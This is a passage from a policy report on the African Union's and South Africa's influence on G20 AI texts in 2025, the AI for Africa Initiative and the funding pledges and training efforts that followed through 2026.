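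The annex does not include community control. Its nearest equivalent is "consent and compensation for rights holders", who could equally be publishers or communities. The main statement calls for respect for local ownership, but only in its passage on languages and traditional knowledge.

The annex also refers to the importance of "data free flow with trust". Japan introduced this phrase to the G20 during its 2019 presidency to describe letting data cross borders while protecting privacy and security. The annex attributes it to the task force's discussions, so it may have come from a delegation rather than the Union's paper.

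The phrase fits poorly with Haddadi's view of data as a strategic asset to be safeguarded, since free flow could make it easier for foreign companies to train their systems on African data. But the Union's strategy does encourage African states to share data with one another across borders, under rules they would write themselves.

In the declaration's AI section, data governance appears only as one item in a list of matters that "must be addressed". William Baloi, a spokesperson for South Africa's government, nevertheless told TechCabal that his government was happy to have given prominence to "AI and data sovereignty for Africa". The leaders mentioned sovereign AI capabilities in that section, but not data sovereignty.

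African researchers had more success with a detailed text in the Digital Economy Working Group. According to Research ICT Africa's *Guidelines for access to data for researchers*, the think tank and two University of Pretoria research groups supported guidelines that the working group included in an annexure to its chair's statement. Research ICT Africa's *Leveraging the G20 and T20 for an African Digital Transformation Agenda* (2025) reports that such material entered through knowledge partners, who presented recommendations at the working group's first two meetings, before members turned to the outcome documents. South Africa's communications department oversaw this process, so an African proposal could enter a G20 text without going through the Union.

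### AUDA-NEPAD's part

In February 2025, the month of the task force's first meeting, the Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, published its own roadmap for 2025–2030 to turn the Continental AI Strategy into practical steps. The agency wanted national rules, university courses and pilot projects in farming, education and health by 2027, and wider use of AI in public services and cross-border trade by 2030.

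The agency also proposed a $200 million fund to invest in AI companies and a $100 million grant fund, each lasting five years. Start-ups would receive 70% of the grants and researchers the rest.

In the roadmap, AUDA-NEPAD calls itself the "Lead Agency for AI Implementation" and gives the Commission and Africa's regional blocs the job of harmonising policy. Under the Continental AI Strategy, however, the Commission is to develop the five-year implementation plan. G20 members that wanted to support the Union's work on AI therefore had two possible partners within it, with overlapping plans.

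The roadmap mentions the G20 only once, in its vision for after 2030, when African voices are to help shape AI rules at the UN, the G20 and the World Trade Organization. It does not mention the task force.

AUDA-NEPAD's account of its G20 work, in African Business' *Africa's Voice at the G20*, covers the engagement groups, which advise the G20 from outside the negotiations. The agency co-chaired a trade and investment group in the business forum (B20), submitted briefs to the think-tank forum (T20) and helped shape recommendations at the youth summit (Y20). The account mentions neither AI nor the task force. In June 2025 the agency's Pamla Gopaul was on the programme of a T20 side event. Research ICT Africa's *Towards Just, Equitable Data and AI Governance in Africa* (2025) describes the event as a chance to discuss the Digital Economy Working Group's priorities. The event could influence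 negotiators, but it gave the agency no part in the drafting.

The Union's rules give AUDA-NEPAD no seat at ministerial meetings on AI. The chair's list of knowledge partners and the declaration's AI section do not mention the agency, and neither passage on Africa mentions the funds it proposed.

No document shows that AUDA-NEPAD directly influenced the G20 texts. It may have influenced them indirectly, because three of its staff contributed to the Continental AI Strategy and the Commission is supposed to draw on AUDA-NEPAD's research when preparing G20 positions.

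### The Union's share and South Africa's

Souhila Amazouz, a senior digital policy official at the African Union Commission, coordinated the Union's technical team for the Continental AI Strategy. She also represented the Union in the Digital Economy Working Group, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Advancing Rights-Respecting AI Governance and Digital Inclusion through G7 and G20* (2025). The working group overlapped with the task force, so the Union had someone close to the negotiations who knew the strategy's wording well. This makes it more likely that the phrase "sovereign AI capabilities" came from the Union itself rather than from a South African official who had read the strategy.

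South Africa had more control over the process, since it chose the deliverables and drafted the texts. The AI for Africa Initiative was already in South Africa's concept note when António endorsed the plan in February. The Union may have helped devise the initiative before then, since its sherpa had visited South Africa in October 2024 to align priorities. The chair's statement credits the Union with developing the initiative in collaboration with the presidency, whereas the South Centre described it as a joint launch.

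Gungubele called South Africa's term "an African presidency", with the Union "close at our side". The texts largely support his description of South Africa leading and the Union supporting. South Africa included a passage on Africa, and the Union probably supplied some of the passage's most distinctive language.

South Africa also lost its own ideas about community control of data and the concentration of the AI market, so it would be unfair to blame it alone for what the Union lost. The passage on Africa survived better than most of the task force's work. The leaders adopted nothing specific from the chair's sections on deepfakes, public services or local languages, but they kept most of the wording on compute, skills, datasets, money and sovereign capabilities.

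## What was promised for AI in Africa and what followed in 2026

The G20 leaders encouraged computing power, training and money for AI in Africa without saying who would provide them. South Africa launched the AI for Africa Initiative with the African Union and UNESCO at a conference in Cape Town on 30 September and 1 October 2025, hoping it would attract providers. As of early December 2026, no report on the initiative's results could be found, and the largest sums announced for African AI were for other schemes.

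### An initiative without an office

In the G20 chair's statement, the ministers did not appoint anyone to run the initiative, give it a budget, secretariat or deadline, or ask anyone to report on its progress. The leaders added none of these in November. The Commission and AUDA-NEPAD were the obvious candidates to run it, but they already had overlapping plans for AI.

The G20 calls the initiative a "voluntary platform". In practice, a government or company can take part by announcing its own project. It chooses the amount, the recipients and the partners, and it does not have to send money through the Union. WeeTracker's *First G20 Summit On African Soil Delivers USD 100 M Startup Fund* (2025) describes a platform that participants can join to share expertise, compute and datasets. The G20 texts do not explain how to join, or how an African university would request computing time.

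A common fund would have given African applicants somewhere to apply for money. At the Cape Town conference, the South Centre (2025) mentioned an "AI for Africa Fund", but only as an idea being explored. G20 leaders did not create one in November.

South Africa made firmer arrangements for continuing some of its other African projects, which its foreign ministry listed in the G20 Research Group's *Successes of South Africa's G20 Presidency* (2025). The African Union and the African Development Bank jointly host a new agenda for trade and investment in Africa. In the Finance Track, existing working groups are to take forward a framework for supporting African economies from 2026 to 2030. But the AI task force was temporary, so when South Africa's presidency ended, no G20 body was responsible for following up the AI initiative.

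The loose arrangement did let partners start work without first negotiating a shared budget. But nobody was responsible if they did nothing.

### The Technology Policy Assistance Facility

UNESCO set up and leads the Technology Policy Assistance Facility, which offers policymakers help in writing a national AI roadmap that suits their country and follows international standards. According to the foreign ministry, it covers five policy areas, "ranging from infrastructure to innovation". G20 governments and developing countries can use it, so it is not specifically for Africa.

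WeeTracker describes the facility as an online resource that draws on international research and experience. UNESCO hopes it will make up for the lack of expertise that can leave countries with patchy or conflicting rules. A small ministry could use it to compare other countries' policies before writing its own, but would have to get computing power or grants elsewhere.

The G20 texts give no budget or staff for the facility. As of early December 2026, there was no known count of the governments it had advised, so it was hard to tell whether governments were using the service or merely had access to a website.

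### Promises made to the initiative

The largest promises concern training. South Africa's foreign ministry wrote that the initiative would reach:

- 15,000 civil servants and 5,000 judicial personnel, who would learn about using AI and the challenges of digital change
- 2,000 teachers and students and 30 education policymakers from 15 African countries
- 1,500 researchers, through a pan-African incubator for AI development

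UNESCO already trains officials in AI and is the natural provider, although the ministry attributes the numbers to the initiative as a whole. The ministry gives no deadline or budget for them and does not define training, which could mean anything from a short online course to months of teaching. The 20,000 civil servants and judicial personnel would average about 360 for each of the Union's 55 member states.

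Britain responded to the initiative with specific projects, which it announced on 1 October 2025 in *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa*. The first is the £2.75 million AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact. Britain's foreign ministry is contributing £1 million, and its partners are Canada's International Development Research Centre and Community Jameel, a philanthropic funder of science. The alliance is part of a wider $7.5 million collaboration with Google's charitable arm.

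Two research organisations, J-PAL and IDInsight, are to run the alliance's work. They will fund experiments to find out which AI tools make a measurable difference to people's lives. The results could save African governments from buying systems that don't work, but the experiments will not give them computing capacity. The experiments will also cover Asia, so Africa will not receive all the money.

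The second British project is an African Hub for AI Safety, Security and Peace at the University of Cape Town. The task force's ministers barely addressed this subject. The hub joins 11 other laboratories in an existing British-Canadian programme, and the UK Government gave no separate figure for its funding. It is to develop tools for detecting AI risks in several African languages and train students and policymakers.

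Germany was more cautious. In *AI for Africa Conference 2025*, its development ministry (BMZ) expressed "strong interest" in G20 members' commitments but named no sum of its own. German and South African officials discussed digital sovereignty, AI in public administration and AI in South African languages. They pointed to cooperation Germany was already funding.

### Larger sums from elsewhere

At the Johannesburg summit, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, pledged $1 billion for African AI through a scheme called "AI for Development". The United Arab Emirates was attending as a guest, as Semafor's *UAE pledges $1B in AI investment into Africa* (2025) notes. Gulf News' *UAE launches $1 billion 'AI for Development' initiative* describes a purely Emirati scheme and does not mention the similarly named AI for Africa Initiative.

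The Abu Dhabi Exports Office runs the scheme with the Emirati foreign aid agency. Mohamed Saif Al Suwaidi, who chairs the office's executive committee, said he wanted to "empower UAE enterprises" to carry out the projects. African governments may therefore receive systems built by Emirati companies, on terms the announcement did not set out. The sum is believable because the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE Hosts Delegation of Africa’s Leading Business and Philanthropic Figures* (2025) puts Emirati state investment in Africa at more than $110 billion between 2019 and 2023.

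A year later the exports office was still promoting the scheme. On 18 November 2026 it held an event in Abu Dhabi to discuss possible uses of AI and ways to finance projects, according to the Arabic-language news report *أبوظبي تستعرض مبادرة بمليار دولار لدعم الذكاء الاصطناعي في إفريقيا* (حماد, 2026). The scheme had originally been announced for African countries, but by then it was for developing countries in general, with a special focus on Africa. It is not clear how much of the $1 billion the office had committed.

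Also around the time of the summit, the G20's business forum announced a $100 million Digital Inclusion Fund for African start-ups. The fund would combine commercial investment with money on easier terms, which lowers the risk for private investors. It covers AI as well as internet connections, financial services, education, health and farming. In November 2025 the organisers were still looking for their main investors and had not opened the fund to applications.

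The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) announced the largest figure, $10 billion, at a forum in Nairobi in February 2026. They hope to raise $1 billion a year for ten years from governments, development banks and private investors. African Business' *Africa Unveils $10bn AI Plan to Power Digital Transformation* calls this a "$10bn commitment", but the two organisations have not put up $10 billion themselves.

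UNDP (2026) reported that its officials had visited the bank in October to move the plan "from launch to delivery". The two organisations intend to start with five countries and reach twenty by the end of 2027. In each country, they will study where AI could raise productivity, then prepare projects for financing, and then bring in investors.

| Scheme | Announced sum | Where the money comes from | Link to the AI for Africa Initiative |
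|---|---|---|---|
| AI Evidence Alliance | £2.75 million | Britain (£1 million) and its partners | Announced in response to it |
| AI for Development | $1 billion | United Arab Emirates | No stated link |
| Digital Inclusion Fund | $100 million | Investors, whom the organisers were still seeking in November 2025 | Separate business forum fund |
| AI 10 Billion | $10 billion over ten years | Governments, development banks and private investors, as a target | Separate plan |

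Only the funding in the first row of the table is a response to the initiative, and it is by far the smallest amount. The rest could still help with the shortages that the Union identified, particularly if it pays for infrastructure, but the Union has no evident control over how the donors spend it.

### What had arrived by December 2026

There are no known figures for how many civil servants, judicial personnel or researchers have received training or support under the initiative, and no public record of anyone supplying computing power through it.

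UNESCO did train officials in 2026, but on a much smaller scale. In May it held a four-day course in Nairobi with the International Telecommunication Union, according to the Joint SDG Fund's *Global Training in Kenya Strengthens Public Sector Leadership for AI* (2026). The European Union paid for it. The 30 participants came from 20 countries, including Pakistan, El Salvador and Vietnam.

UNESCO and the Kenya School of Government are also offering Kenyan officials an online course on AI, with a target of training 20,000 by 2027. That is more civil servants than the initiative promised to train across the whole continent. If UNESCO counted them, it could meet the initiative's target with training it was already planning. The Joint SDG Fund, which supports the course, does not connect it with the initiative.

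In September 2026, the African Development Bank launched free AI training for African public officials with UNDP's AI hub, Google and Apolitical, as reported in allAfrica's *African Development Bank Group and Partners Launch Free Ai Training* (2026). The training was also outside the initiative.

UNESCO and others may have done more for the initiative than they have made public. But the G20 put nobody in charge of collecting results, so progress could go unrecorded. An African government has no easy way to find out which promises have yet to be fulfilled.

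### A narrower agenda under the United States

The United States took over the G20 presidency in December 2025 and chose three themes: less regulation, affordable and secure energy, and new technology. Fabricius wrote in *On Paper, It Was Africa's G20* that this sounded "ominously like open season for business". South Africa had chaired about 130 official meetings, including 25 at ministerial level. The Institute for Security Studies article *Has the AU successfully taken Africa's G20 baton from South Africa?* reports that the American programme had only four ministerial meetings before the leaders' summit.

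AI stayed on the agenda after the cuts, as the text that ministers agreed in Chapel Hill shows. Much of the discussion took place in the Innovation Working Group, where the African Union tried to broaden the American focus on developing technology faster. According to Alfaro-Pelico, the Union argued that AI's benefits for African hospitals, farms and public offices depend first on reliable electricity, affordable internet access, local datasets and tests in African languages, and only then on how good the most advanced models are. The Union also pointed out that sub-Saharan Africa spends only about 0.38% of its output on research and development.

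The Union's practical requests were for flexible intellectual property rules, regulatory sandboxes (schemes that let companies try out products under supervision) and standards that small firms can meet. It worried that early technical standards could shut African companies out of digital markets before they entered them. These requests suited a presidency interested in deregulation and would require little of other members. But they were much more modest than the help with computing capacity that the Union had sought in its 2024 strategy. Alfaro-Pelico does not mention the AI for Africa Initiative.

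South Africa could not promote the initiative itself because the United States excluded it from the G20's 2026 meetings. As the previous host, it would normally have worked with the United States and Britain in the troika. The American invitation list for the Miami summit, scheduled for 14 and 15 December 2026, left out South Africa and added Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). The African Union was the only African member invited.

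The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called on the United States to invite South Africa. Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026) reports that Roelf Meyer, South Africa's ambassador in Washington, replied in October that his country had moved on. Meyer said South Africa would still attend the business forum in Washington in November.

### Did the Union push back?

The Institute for Security Studies saw "little pushback" from the Union as the United States dropped most of South Africa's agenda. It cited the finance ministers' meeting in Asheville, North Carolina, where China withheld its support from four paragraphs of the text, while the Union and all the other members accepted all of it. The text included a passage welcoming the "successful streamlining" of the Finance Track, which the institute read as approval for dropping South Africa's work on development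 finance.

The African Union gives a different account of its diplomacy. It says its sherpa, Francisca Tatchouop Belobe, told member states at the April retreat in Equatorial Guinea that the Union had raised South Africa's exclusion through "the appropriate diplomatic channels". She warned that the exclusion could undermine the G20's inclusiveness and its practice of deciding by consensus, but she also wanted Africa to get as much as possible out of the American presidency.

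These two aims were hard to combine. A public quarrel with Washington might have reduced the Union's influence in the working groups, where it was the only African member present. Private diplomacy avoided that risk, but it did not get South Africa invited. Merz's public appeal had not secured an invitation by the end of October either, so a more public protest from the Union might have made no difference.

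The Union's lack of openness is harder to defend. It planned to adopt a roadmap for its work across the G20 at the retreat. Priyal Singh, a researcher at the institute, says the retreat produced one, but according to the ISS article, the Union does not seem to have published it. Singh also found a lack of regular public information about the Union's negotiating aims and what it had gained. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Union asked for any follow-up to the AI for Africa Initiative.

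Alfaro-Pelico is more favourable and describes "intensive" work by several Commission departments in both G20 tracks during the first half of the year. This is compatible with the institute's criticism, since a delegation can be busy in working groups while saying almost nothing in public. But Alfaro-Pelico mostly describes the positions the Union took and gives no example of another member changing its position.

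South Africa also kept some influence through the Union. Paul-Simon Handy, the institute's regional director in Addis Ababa, said South Africa was helping to organise the Union's G20 meetings and frame its contributions. The institute suggested that the Union might be waiting for the British presidency, but warned that a year of silence could lower expectations of what Africa can get from the G20.

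### Britain's plans for 2027

Belobe looked forward to "the restoration of regular order" under Britain, and Meyer said South Africa was already talking to the British government about 2027. Fabricius hoped Britain would revive at least the best parts of South Africa's agenda.

Britain's main stated plan for AI focuses instead on human oversight. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), Britain will use its presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

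Three of those four subjects concern safety, which the G20 said very little about in 2025. Compute, training and datasets for Africa would fit most easily under beneficial use, but Britain would have to choose to include them. The safety hub in Cape Town may be a better opportunity. Britain already funds it in response to the AI for Africa Initiative, and the hub's researchers could contribute to work on risks and independent checks.
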